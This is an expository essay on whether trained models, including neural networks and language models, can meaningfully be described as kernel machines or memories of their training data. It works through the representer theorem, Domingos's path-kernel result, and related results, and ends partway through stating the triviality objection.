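# Triviality Objections to Describing Learned Functions as Kernel Machines or Memories

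## Kernels, stored examples and the representer theorem

A kernel machine is a predictor that stores a set of examples, scores how similar a new input is to each of them, and adds up the scores using fixed weights. Several theorems show how to rewrite other trained models, including neural networks, as sums of much the same kind over their training data. Some authors conclude, roughly, that a language model whose output equals such a sum is a kind of lookup table, a system that answers by finding the input in a stored list of input-output pairs. Critics raise the triviality objection, which is that almost any function can be rewritten this way, so we learn little about how a model works from the fact that it can be.

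The question matters to people who call language models memorizers. They usually claim, loosely, that a model recombines text from its training data and answers new questions by drawing on old answers to similar ones. Writing the model as a sum over training examples would make this claim exact, because the sum would list the examples that contributed to any output and the size of each contribution. That list would bear on whose writing an answer draws on, and on whether a good test score is evidence of more than a large store of near matches. But if the same sort of list exists for functions that nobody would call memorized, it doesn't support the claim that language models memorize. Whether such a list supports the claim depends on what kernels are and on what the representer theorem, the oldest theorem of the family, proves.

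### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product of their feature vectors: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The rule φ that turns an input into its feature vector is the feature map. Sutherland (2024), in *Kernels*, a set of lecture notes, begins with cubic polynomials in one variable. For a number x and a constant c > 0, let

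φ(x) = (√(c³), √(3c²) x, √(3c) x², x³).

The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) simplifies to the cubic polynomial kernel, (xx′ + c)³. With c = 1, x = 2 and x′ = 3, computing the inner product and evaluating the kernel directly both give 343. Evaluating the kernel directly saves computation in higher dimensions, where a polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has on the order of d^ℓ coefficients but the kernel takes only about d steps to compute.

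The most common kernel is the Gaussian, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ controls how quickly it falls. Its feature vectors have infinitely many entries because the power series of the exponential function contains terms of every degree, which give polynomial features of every degree.

Some of these scores measure "similarity" only loosely. Under the cubic kernel with c = 1, the number 1 scores 8 against itself and 1,331 against the number 10. The Gaussian kernel gives closer inputs higher scores, but it measures distance in whatever coordinates the inputs are given in. David Corfield (2021), in a discussion of kernel methods on the nForum, gives the example of handwritten digits stored as 900 grey-scale values. Shifting a "1" two pixels to the right changes its representation greatly, though any reader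 sees the same digit. Describing a model as a matcher of similar examples therefore does not specify what counts as similar.

A symmetric score has to pass a test before it counts as a kernel. It must be positive definite, which means that for any finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Suppose a score gives each of two inputs a similarity of 1 with itself and 2 with the other. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, the double sum is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so the score is not positive definite. Every inner product of feature vectors is positive definite, because the double sum is then the squared length of Σᵢ cᵢ φ(xᵢ). Conversely, every symmetric positive definite function has a feature map. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, build one by sending each input x to the function K(·, x), which records the similarity of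 x to every possible input. Their construction requires only that the inputs form a nonempty set, so it covers strings and documents as well as vectors.

### Kernel machines and function spaces

In symbols, a kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where the xᵢ are stored examples, b is a constant offset (often zero), and the coefficients aᵢ do not depend on x. That last condition does a good deal of work. If the coefficients could change with the input, the formula would put hardly any restriction on f.

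Each kernel K also has a function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains all finite sums Σᵢ αᵢ K(·, zᵢ), where the centres zᵢ can be any possible inputs. The inner product of two such sums, with coefficients αᵢ and βⱼ and centres zᵢ and z′ⱼ, is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ βⱼ K(zᵢ, z′ⱼ). The space also contains the limits of sequences of these sums that converge under this inner product. For any f in the space, the inner product of f with K(·, x) is f(x). This is the reproducing property, and the proof of the representer theorem depends on it.

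The inner product supplies a norm, ‖f‖, which measures the size of a function under that kernel. Two kernels can have the same functions but assign them different norms. For example, Sutherland's cubic kernels contain exactly the cubic polynomials for every value of c. The function x³ has norm 1 in all of them, but the function x has norm 0.577 when c = 1 and 0.058 when c = 10, so a procedure that penalizes large norms will tend more towards straight lines when c = 10. For the Gaussian kernel, a small norm means smoothness, because the difference between f(x) and f(x′) is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between the feature vectors of x and x′.

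### A fit with two examples

Take two training examples with labels 1 and 0, and a Gaussian kernel under which they have similarity 0.5. The table of kernel values, or kernel matrix, is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. With no offset, a kernel machine that reproduces both labels must satisfy

a₁ + 0.5 a₂ = 1
0.5 a₁ + a₂ = 0.

The second equation gives a₂ = −0.5 a₁. Substituting it into the first gives 0.75 a₁ = 1, so a₁ = 1.333 and a₂ = −0.667, and the predictor is f(x) = 1.333 K(x, x₁) − 0.667 K(x, x₂).

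A lookup table for the same data would store the labels, 1 and 0, whereas the kernel machine stores the coefficients 1.333 and −0.667, each of which depends on both examples. The first coefficient is larger than its label because the negative term lowers the prediction at x₁. The second is negative because the first example would otherwise raise the prediction at x₂ to 0.667. If the second label were 0.5, the coefficients would be 1 and 0. The second example would then contribute nothing to any prediction, although the function would still pass through its label.

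In practice, people rarely require an exact fit. Kernel ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus λ‖f‖², where λ > 0 controls how strongly a large norm is penalized. Sutherland derives its coefficients as (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix, n the number of examples, I the identity matrix and y the list of labels. As λ shrinks to zero, the coefficients approach 1.333 and −0.667. With λ = 0.1 they are 1.008 and −0.420, the predictions at the two examples move to 0.798 and 0.084, and the squared norm drops from 1.333 to 0.770. Corfield compares this trade-off to heat flow. Heat sources are placed at the positive examples and cold ones at the negative examples, the heat spreads for a fixed time, and the temperature is then measured elsewhere. Extreme starting temperatures can force a match to any labels, but a match from modest ones deserves more trust.

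### The representer theorem

In the two-example fit the sum over examples was an assumption. The representer theorem derives it. Schölkopf and colleagues credit the original version, for squared error with a squared-norm penalty, to a 1971 paper by George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba, and extend it to a much wider class of problems. Fix a kernel K and training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Choose any loss that depends on f only through its values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and any strictly increasing function g. Then every function in the kernel's function space that minimizes

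loss(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖f‖)

has the form f = Σᵢ aᵢ K(·, xᵢ), a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training examples.

The proof starts from the subspace spanned by the functions K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ), which has at most n dimensions. Projecting f onto this subspace gives f = s + v, where s is a weighted sum of these functions and v is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the inner product of v with K(·, xⱼ) is v(xⱼ), so v is zero at every training input. Hence f and s take the same values there and have the same loss. But ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖² by Pythagoras' theorem, so g(‖f‖) is greater than g(‖s‖) unless v = 0. A minimizer f must therefore have v = 0, which makes it a weighted sum of the training kernels.

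The argument needs the penalty but not a convex loss, and a version with an unpenalized offset b also holds. Schölkopf and colleagues note that if g is only nondecreasing, some minimizer is still a sum over the examples, but others may not be. Without a penalty, one can add to a minimizer any function in the space that is zero at the training inputs, and the result fits equally well.

The theorem applies to minimizers of a regularized loss in one kernel's function space, not to all functions or all trained models. For example, adding a third Gaussian bump, K(·, z), at some other point z to the two-example fit gives a function in the same space that cannot be written as a weighted sum of the bumps at x₁ and x₂. Sums over n fixed centres form a space of at most n dimensions, while the Gaussian kernel's function space has infinitely many. The theorem also doesn't automatically cover neural networks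 trained on examples. Training adjusts a network's weights, and nothing guarantees that the result minimizes a regularized loss in the function space of some kernel fixed in advance. Claims about networks need a separate argument, such as the one that constructs a "path kernel" from the course of training.

Even where the theorem applies, the sum over examples is only one way to write the learned function. Suppose a cubic kernel machine has a thousand training examples. Its output Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) equals w · φ(x), where w = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(xᵢ) is a list of four numbers. One could delete all thousand examples, keep the four numbers, and make identical predictions. Shalizi (2026), in *How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods*, describes the technique as "hiding a basis expansion in the guise of a sum over data points". Both formulas give the same input-output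 function, and either may or may not match how a given system computes it. For a Gaussian kernel, the sum over examples is the shorter form, since the feature vector is infinite and the list of examples is finite.

Kernel ridge regression also has a probabilistic description, because it is equivalent to Gaussian process regression. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) discuss this long-known equivalence in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as a random draw, with the kernel as its covariance, and predicts the function's mean given the noisy data. The two methods make identical predictions when the penalty λ equals the noise variance divided by the number of examples. A statistician could therefore describe the same predictor as a sum over stored examples, a penalized best fit or an updated expectation.

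### Universal kernels

Results on universal kernels also involve sums of kernels, and readers can easily confuse them with the representer theorem. Steinwart (2001) introduced the term in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines*. A continuous kernel on a compact set (for ordinary vectors, a closed and bounded one) is universal if the functions it generates can approximate every continuous function on the set as closely as desired, measured by the largest error at any point. *Universal Kernels* (Micchelli, Xu and Zhang, 2006) defines universality directly in terms of sums, requiring that for every compact set of inputs, every continuous function on it and every tolerance, some finite sum of kernels with centres in that set stays within the tolerance of the function at every point.

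Unlike the Gaussian kernel, a polynomial kernel of fixed degree is not universal. In Steinwart's example of how badly it can fail, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow stripes, separated by small gaps, and the stripes are labeled +1 and −1 in turn. The labels contain no noise and the classes never touch, but a cubic changes sign at most three times, so it cannot match the alternating labels. With 110 stripes, every cubic misclassifies at least 40 percent of inputs, and with more stripes the error rate approaches 50 percent, which is chance level.

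The location of the centres matters most for the question of memory. The definition of universality allows as many centres as the approximation requires, anywhere in the set, whereas the representer theorem places them at the training inputs. So the fact that sums of Gaussian kernels can approximate any continuous function does not imply that a given model is a sum of Gaussian kernels over its own training examples. In the two-example fit, requiring the predictor to take the values 1 and 0 at the two examples determines its coefficients, which give it the value 0.561 at the midpoint. The straight line through the same two points has the value 0.5 there. A sum of Gaussian kernels with enough centres elsewhere can approximate that line arbitrarily closely on a bounded interval, but no sum centred only on the two examples can match it.

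The two results are connected in the limit of infinite data. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, ask whether the sums given by the representer theorem can approach any target function as the number of examples grows without bound. The kernel must be universal for this to happen. Because universality concerns this limit, it gives neither a guarantee for a single model with a single training set nor the number of terms required. Micchelli and colleagues leave open how the number of kernels needed for a given error compares with the number of features needed.

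### Kernel machines and kernel smoothing

Statisticians use the word "kernel" for another method that also consults stored examples, and it looks more like memory than a kernel machine does. Shalizi traces the shared name to integrals in mathematical physics. In the 1950s, statisticians who were estimating the power spectra of radio signals found that they could steady their noisy estimates by averaging neighbouring values with a bell-shaped weighting function. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently applied the idea to regression. Their kernel smoother predicts

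S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = G(x − xᵢ) / Σⱼ G(x − xⱼ),

where G is a probability density such as the Gaussian. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the prediction is an average of the stored labels. Nobody has to solve for coefficients, because the labels themselves go into the formula. But each weight contains a denominator that changes with x, and a kernel machine's coefficients must not change with x.

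The two-example data show how much the two methods' predictions can differ. Below, one step is the distance between the two examples, and both methods use the same Gaussian function.

| Position of the new input | Kernel machine | Kernel smoother |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps beyond the first example | 0.082 | 0.970 |
| One step beyond the first example | 0.625 | 0.889 |
| At the first example (label 1) | 1.000 | 0.667 |
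| Midway between the examples | 0.561 | 0.500 |
| At the second example (label 0) | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| One step beyond the second example | −0.250 | 0.111 |

The kernel machine reproduces both labels, but its output is negative in places even though neither label is, and it approaches zero far from the data. The smoother's output always lies strictly between the two labels, and far from the data it is close to the label of the nearest example. If either method resembles a lookup table, it is the smoother. A theorem that writes a model as a kernel machine therefore does not show that the model averages stored labels.

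Shalizi leaves two exercises on the difference between the two predictors. The easier is to show that, with G itself as the kernel, no fixed coefficients make them equal at every input. The harder is to show that no combination of coefficients and kernel makes them equal. This harder claim is true if the kernel is chosen before any data arrive, but false if it is chosen afterwards. With a single stored example, the smoother returns that example's label everywhere, so a kernel chosen in advance would need K(·, x₁) to be constant for every possible x₁. A constant kernel cannot reproduce a smoother that has two examples with different labels. After the data arrive, however, one can choose K(x, x′) = S(x)S(x′), which is positive definite and reproduces the fitted smoother exactly.

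## The claim that a trained network stores and matches its examples

The representer theorem does not automatically cover neural networks, so the claim that a trained network stores and matches its examples needs a different argument. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives a theorem that writes the functions gradient descent finds as a sum over the training data, whatever the architecture. Deep networks can represent some functions exponentially more compactly than shallow models can, which seems to rule out reducing them to kernel machines, but the theorem concerns only the functions that gradient descent finds.

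### Deriving the sum

Let f(x) be the output of a model with parameters w₁, …, w_d, and let the training examples be (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The total loss L is the sum of the losses on the individual examples. Let ℓ′ᵢ be the derivative of the i-th loss with respect to f(xᵢ). If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′ᵢ is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which is negative when the output is too low.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. As the step size shrinks to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path called gradient flow, along which

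dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ.

Now take any query x. By the chain rule, the output on x changes during training at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt).

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs on the training examples, so a second use of the chain rule gives dwⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ. Substituting this and changing the order of the two sums gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ).

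The inner sum is the tangent kernel, Kₜ(x, xᵢ). It is the inner product of the model's parameter gradients at the two inputs, evaluated at the parameters the model has at time t. It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output on xᵢ also raise the output on x. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

This is already a sum over training examples. To make it look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel added up along the training path. The result is

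f_T(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ) + b,

where b is the output of the untrained model and aᵢ is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

A model with one parameter shows what the sum contains. Suppose f(x) = wx starts at w = 0 and is trained to convergence on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with half the squared error as the loss. The parameter ends at 2, so the output for the query x = 100 is 200. The integral for the first example contributes 40 of this, and the integral for the second contributes 160. The second example contributes more because its larger input made its errors move w further.

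### What Domingos concludes

This representation is a better reason to describe the network as a memory than the universality of the Gaussian kernel. The centres are the model's own training examples, and the kernel and coefficients come from the training run that produced the model. Like the output, each parameter equals its starting value plus a sum of terms, one per training example. Each term in a parameter's sum is built from the model's gradient at that example.

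Domingos therefore describes the weights of a deep network as a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradient. On this account, the network processes a query by matching it against every example at once and adding up the results. The parameters hold all the examples added together, so neither storage nor matching time grows with the number of examples. He can thus answer the objection that a trained network keeps no copy of its training set.

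Inputs can be similar under the path kernel without looking alike. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks may be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but close together in gradient space. People who try to explain a network's output by finding nearby training examples usually measure distance in a simple space, such as Euclidean distance between inputs. The path kernel would define the space they should use instead.

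Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data", and uses the equivalence to explain several observations about deep networks. One is that networks that generalize well still often seem to replay whole training instances. Another is that their performance can drop quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training instance, which Domingos says is expected of kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces.

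Most ambitiously, Domingos doubts that deep learning works by discovering new ways to represent data, as most researchers think. Older methods rely on features that people define in advance. In his view, deep networks also use predefined features, namely the gradients of a function that the architecture fixes before training, and gradient descent only selects among them. If he is right, machine learning still lacks a good method for discovering representations, and he suggests that it may need entirely new methods.

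### Coefficients that depend on the query

In his first remark on the theorem, Domingos notes that aᵢ and b depend on the query x, unlike in ordinary kernel machines. The offset b is the untrained model's output, which usually varies with the input. The coefficient aᵢ is an average weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), which changes with the query. Domingos replies that the coefficients still play much the same role as example weights in ordinary kernel machines, because examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get larger coefficients. But this does not meet the condition that a kernel machine's coefficients be the same for every query.

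If a model is linear in its parameters, its tangent kernel stays constant during training, so the weighting cancels and each aᵢ is a plain average over time, the same for every query. For most other models, the coefficients vary with the query. For example, f(x) = wx + w²x²/2 can be trained from w = 0 on the single example x₁ = 1 with label 1.5, stopping when w reaches 0.5. That example's coefficient is then 1.160 for the query x = 1, 1.146 for x = 2 and 1.611 for x = −3.

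No coefficient exists at about x = −3.67. The gradients at x and x₁ point in opposite directions early in training and in the same direction later, so the positive and negative contributions to the path kernel cancel exactly, leaving it at zero. The trained model's output there is −0.150, which no coefficient multiplied by zero can produce. The integrated formula still holds at this point because it never divides by the path kernel. The last step, which does divide by it to make the formula look like a kernel machine, fails. Even where that step works, calling the coefficient an "average" is loose, because its weights can be negative.

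The second remark makes every coefficient the constant −1 by leaving ℓ′ᵢ inside the integral and treating all of ∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt as the similarity score. But this score need not be symmetric, since it includes the error on xᵢ but not the error on x. Suppose that at some moment the output is too low by 1 on one training example and by 0.2 on another, and that the tangent kernel between them is 0.5. The weighted score is −0.1 when the first is the query and the second is the stored example, and −0.5 when the roles are exchanged. A kernel has to be symmetric, so this score is generally not a kernel.

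### Finite steps and practical optimizers

The derivation also assumes infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite ones. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove this assumption for classifiers. They draw a straight line between the parameters before and after each step and integrate the query's gradient along it. The training examples' gradients stay fixed at their values from the start of the step, because those gradients determined the step. Each step's contribution to the output is then exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and so is the total.

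This treats queries and training examples differently, which would again break the symmetry. Bell and colleagues restore it by tagging every input as a training point or a query and letting the feature map depend on the tag. The resulting function is symmetric and positive definite on tagged inputs, but it need not be continuous, since the same image can have different feature vectors depending on its tag.

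The derivation so far gives one kernel machine per training step, added together. Merging them into a single machine requires each example's loss derivative to stay constant throughout training. The derivation meets this requirement by counting the log-softmax, which turns a classifier's raw scores into log-probabilities, as the last layer of the network. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. The untrained network must also give the same output on every input, so its final layer of weights is set to zero at the start.

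The kernel machines from each training step can be merged into one if the log-softmax is counted as part of the network, but not if it is counted as part of the loss. The network's predictions are the same either way. The log-softmax is usually counted as part of the loss, and an example's loss derivative then shrinks as the network learns to classify it correctly. Counting it as part of the network moves that shrinkage into the gradients, and so into the kernel. All examples then have coefficients of the same size, and every difference in their influence comes from the kernel. For squared error, the derivative keeps changing, so the sum remains an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each step.

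Under these conditions, the kernel formula matches the network very closely. On a toy problem with three classes in 100 dimensions, it reproduced a small network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the match depended on the number of evaluations used to approximate the integral within each training step. A single evaluation per step, which corresponds to earlier versions of the path kernel, gave visibly wrong predictions, while 200 gave an accurate match.

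Bell and colleagues analyse full-batch training, where each step uses all the data. In practice, people train networks on small random batches, often with momentum or an adaptive step size for each parameter. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to these methods. It replaces the sequence of random steps with a continuous random process that has nearly the same average behaviour, and derives a formula for the expected output. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the expected output is the initial output minus the expected value of the familiar sum of loss derivatives times tangent kernels, with an error at most proportional to the learning rate.

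Momentum changes the formula by giving older gradient signals exponentially decaying weights and comparing the query's gradient at one time with a training example's gradient at an earlier time. RMSprop rescales the inner product so that parameters with large past gradients count for less. Adam combines both changes, but its error bound is weaker, proportional to the square root of the learning rate. The proofs require smooth networks, so they do not fully cover networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Training may repeatedly cross the points where these units switch on or off. Since the loss derivatives remain inside the integrals, the extension does not remove the dependence that Domingos pointed out in his first remark.

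### The feature-space memory view

Guo and colleagues interpret their results as support for a "feature-space memory view" of learning. On this view, training stores information from the data in the model's gradient features, and the model predicts by retrieving that information and weighting each training example by its similarity to the query.

The experiments show how similarity under the tangent kernel develops during training. In one, a network learned to tell points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disk. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes. The 100 nearest by the tangent kernel changed during training until most had the same label as the chosen point. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the similarities between images depended little on class before training. Afterwards,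 images of the same class were highly similar and images of different classes had similarities near zero.

Other experiments used inputs unlike the training data. When Guo and colleagues trained a network only on the digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters in gradient space but the digits 5 to 9 did not. Letters showed uniformly low similarity to all the digits a network had learned. A network trained on handwritten digits did fairly well on printed versions of seven of the ten digits and poorly on the other three. Its accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had more similar gradients. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network mainly memorizes and interpolates within its training distribution.

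The results do show failures outside the training data, but a network can fail to extrapolate for reasons other than matching stored examples. Guo and colleagues describe one themselves. They trained a network with six ReLU units to fit the line y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98, and set one unit to switch on only above x = 2. No training example activated that unit, so training never adjusted it. On inputs above 2, it switched on and disturbed the prediction. This untuned unit caused the error, and a model that stored no examples could fail in the same way.

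The change in similarities during training also bears on Domingos's doubt that networks discover new representations. The architecture does fix f as a function of inputs and parameters together, but the path kernel uses gradients at the parameters the model passed through in training, which depend on the data. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed width gives two images the same similarity before and after training, while the tangent kernel comes to group images by class. One can describe this change as selecting features from a fixed set. But if the set includes every representation the architecture can express, selecting the right one is hard to distinguish from discovering it.

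### A linear layer as a record of its training

A second kind of result treats the inside of a network as a memory, and in one case needs no approximation at all. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, point out that each gradient step adds to this matrix the outer product of two vectors. One is the input xₜ that the layer received, and the other is the error signal eₜ that training sent back to it, scaled by the learning rate. The trained matrix is therefore

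W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ,

and for any query x

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x).

The right-hand side has the form of a key-value memory. The keys are past inputs, the values are past error signals, and the layer adds up the values, weighting each by the inner product of its key with the query. Irie and colleagues call the weights xₜ · x "attention", after a similar operation in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The identity holds for every linear layer trained by gradient descent, including one that learned nothing useful. Its simplest form dates to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early one-layer network, and Irie and colleagues state that none of their mathematics is new.

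This form is also not the only one possible, as Irie and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a layer with two inputs and one output starts at zero and takes two training steps, with keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 0.5 and −0.2. Its weights become (0.3, −0.2). For the query (2, 1), the memory gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. A memory with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 0.3 and −0.2 gives the same output for every query, although the layer never received the input (0, 1). The first memory has the advantage that its entries come from training.

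Irie and colleagues then found in experiments that the attention weights track a network's behaviour, including its mistakes. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and recorded every input to every linear layer, which filled 384,000 memory slots. For each test image, they added up the attention weights by class. When the network classified an image correctly, the class with the largest total in the last layer matched the network's answer 84.7 percent of the time. When the network was wrong, the class with the largest total matched its wrong answer 60.1 percent of the time and the true label 20.6 percent of the time.

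The individual matches were less consistent. For one image of a 6, some of the highest-scoring training images were zeros, and only the totals favoured the right class. In a small language model, the search gave more intuitive results. For a query sentence about a warship, beginning "Her principal role", the three best matches were similarly structured sentences about other warships. They did not include a sentence about the singer Nina Simone that had much the same structure.

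In another experiment, the network learned MNIST first and then Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. Irie and colleagues observe that nothing is forgotten in the dual form, since the sum still contains every key and value from the first task. Yet accuracy on MNIST fell from 97 to 45 percent. In one case the network classified a clear handwritten 1 as a 3, apparently because of interference from pictures of dresses, which shared the label 3. Masking the clothing terms in the sum would restore the earlier performance, but the network stores only the total, and nobody can separate the terms without a record kept during training. This is also why they cannot apply their method to a network that somebody else has already trained.

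They also note that the attention weights show which training inputs a layer combines, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful output. The analysis leaves out the values, and when they included the size of the error vectors, they found no consistent pattern. Above the first layer, the keys are the activations that the network produced during training on an example, and these depend on what it had learned by then. Some of the processing that a "match" is supposed to explain has therefore already happened when the matching starts.

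### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The entries in the other well-known memory reading are not training examples. A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of its parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of a feed-forward layer, leaving out constant terms, as

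Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where the vectors kᵢ come from the layer's first weight matrix, the vectors vᵢ come from its second, and g is the ReLU function. They call each kᵢ a key and each vᵢ a value. Any layer of this shape fits the description, even one with random weights, because the formula is just two matrix multiplications written out term by term. The keys and values are learned parameters, and their number depends on the width of the layer and not on the size of the training set.

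Experiments are needed to find out what the keys respond to. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were often shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows.

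The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the text that best activated the value's key. In the first ten layers this almost never happened. From the eleventh layer the rate climbed to 3.5 percent, still low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected from random guesses.

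In at least about 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every entry, whereas a lookup table's prediction should usually match that of some stored entry. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the entries in a layer. When the layer's top word did match an entry's, the predicted word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens (words or pieces of words) in 43 percent. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual entries may hold ready-made answers for very common patterns.

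Even the word "memory" is optional here. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula but calls the values "feature vectors". (Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to extract interpretable features from a model.) Both names fit the layer, and choosing between them doesn't change the evidence about what activates each key.

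### From a sum over examples to "only memorizes"

The choice between memory and features also comes up in Domingos's theorem. His derivation contains a double sum, over examples and over parameters, and he groups it by example. If one integrates the earlier line, df(x)/dt = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt), before expanding the loss, the result is

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σⱼ ∫ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt) dt.

This sum has one term per parameter, and no term refers to a training example. It gives the same output as the sum over examples and appears one step earlier in the same proof.

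Ordinary kernel machines allow the same regrouping, as in the cubic example, where four numbers replaced a thousand stored examples. The general case appears as an exercise in Shalizi's history of the two kernel methods. Many kernels have the form K(x, z) = Σⱼ λⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(z), where the φⱼ are fixed functions and the λⱼ are nonnegative numbers. Substituting this into Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) gives Σⱼ bⱼ φⱼ(x), with bⱼ = λⱼ Σᵢ aᵢ φⱼ(xᵢ). Shalizi describes kernel methods as hiding this basis expansion. Because the same function can be written either way, writing it as a sum over examples no more shows that the model only memorizes than writing it as a sum over features shows that it only computes features.

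The list of contributions also depends on how the model was trained. The one-parameter model above ended at w = 2, and for the query 100 the list credited 40 to one example and 160 to the other. If the only training example had been (5, 10), the model would also have ended at w = 2 and answered 200, but the list would credit all 200 to that example. The two models are identical and do the same multiplication when they run. The list therefore records how the model got its parameters, which is useful to someone who wants to know whose writing influenced a language model. But it doesn't show whether the model works by matching a query to stored examples when it runs.

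A defender of the memory view can accept this and still argue that the network matches all its examples at once, in superposition, inside the multiplication. But the defender must then explain what makes the similarity score high or low, and most of the learning in a deep network seems to go into determining that. Bell and colleagues examined the kernel values of individual training points on their toy problem and found that the values did not track distance from the query. In most directions they were higher far from the training data, where a Gaussian kernel would fall to zero. Bell and colleagues concluded that most contributions to a prediction measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. In their view, the network mainly uses a wide range of data to fit a transformation of the space, then does a trivial calculation on the result. This is close to the view of deep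 learning that Domingos set out to question, though they reached it using a more exact version of his own formula.

It also weakens his explanation of brittleness. The textbook he cites on how kernel estimators behave deals largely with kernel smoothers, not kernel machines. Networks may well be brittle, but calling them kernel machines does not explain why, because a kernel learned in training need not favour nearby inputs.

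Shalizi raises a more general difficulty with this kind of inference in his notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). He shows that the attention layers of transformers perform kernel smoothing. The query is the current position in a text, the stored items are positions in the same text, and the output is a weighted average of their values. Shalizi remarks that the training data is not kept for comparison, since the weights take up much less memory than the training corpus. His result about attention is therefore no evidence for Domingos's claim, although both involve kernels and stored items.

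He follows the heading "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" with a second reaction, "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!", and he means both. Attention is a form of kernel smoothing, an old statistical method, and he finds the new vocabulary needlessly obscure. But many able researchers worked on kernel methods in machine learning for years without getting anything like the results of modern language models. Recognizing the old method in the new system made him wonder what else people were missing about tools they thought they understood.

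Domingos's theorem describes a trained network as a kernel machine, but it doesn't limit the network to what earlier kernel machines could do. Those mostly used kernels that people had chosen by hand, whereas the theorem's path kernel depends on the architecture and on everything the network learned during training. Someone who hears that a network is "just" a kernel machine will tend to assume that it has the same limits as the earlier ones.

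## How cheaply any function can be written as a sum over examples

Stated as an argument, the triviality objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Theorems such as Domingos's write a trained model's output as a weighted sum of similarities between the input and stored examples.
2. One can write almost any function as a weighted sum of this kind, including functions that nobody would call memorized.
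3. A description that fits almost every function gives little information about how a system computes any one of them.
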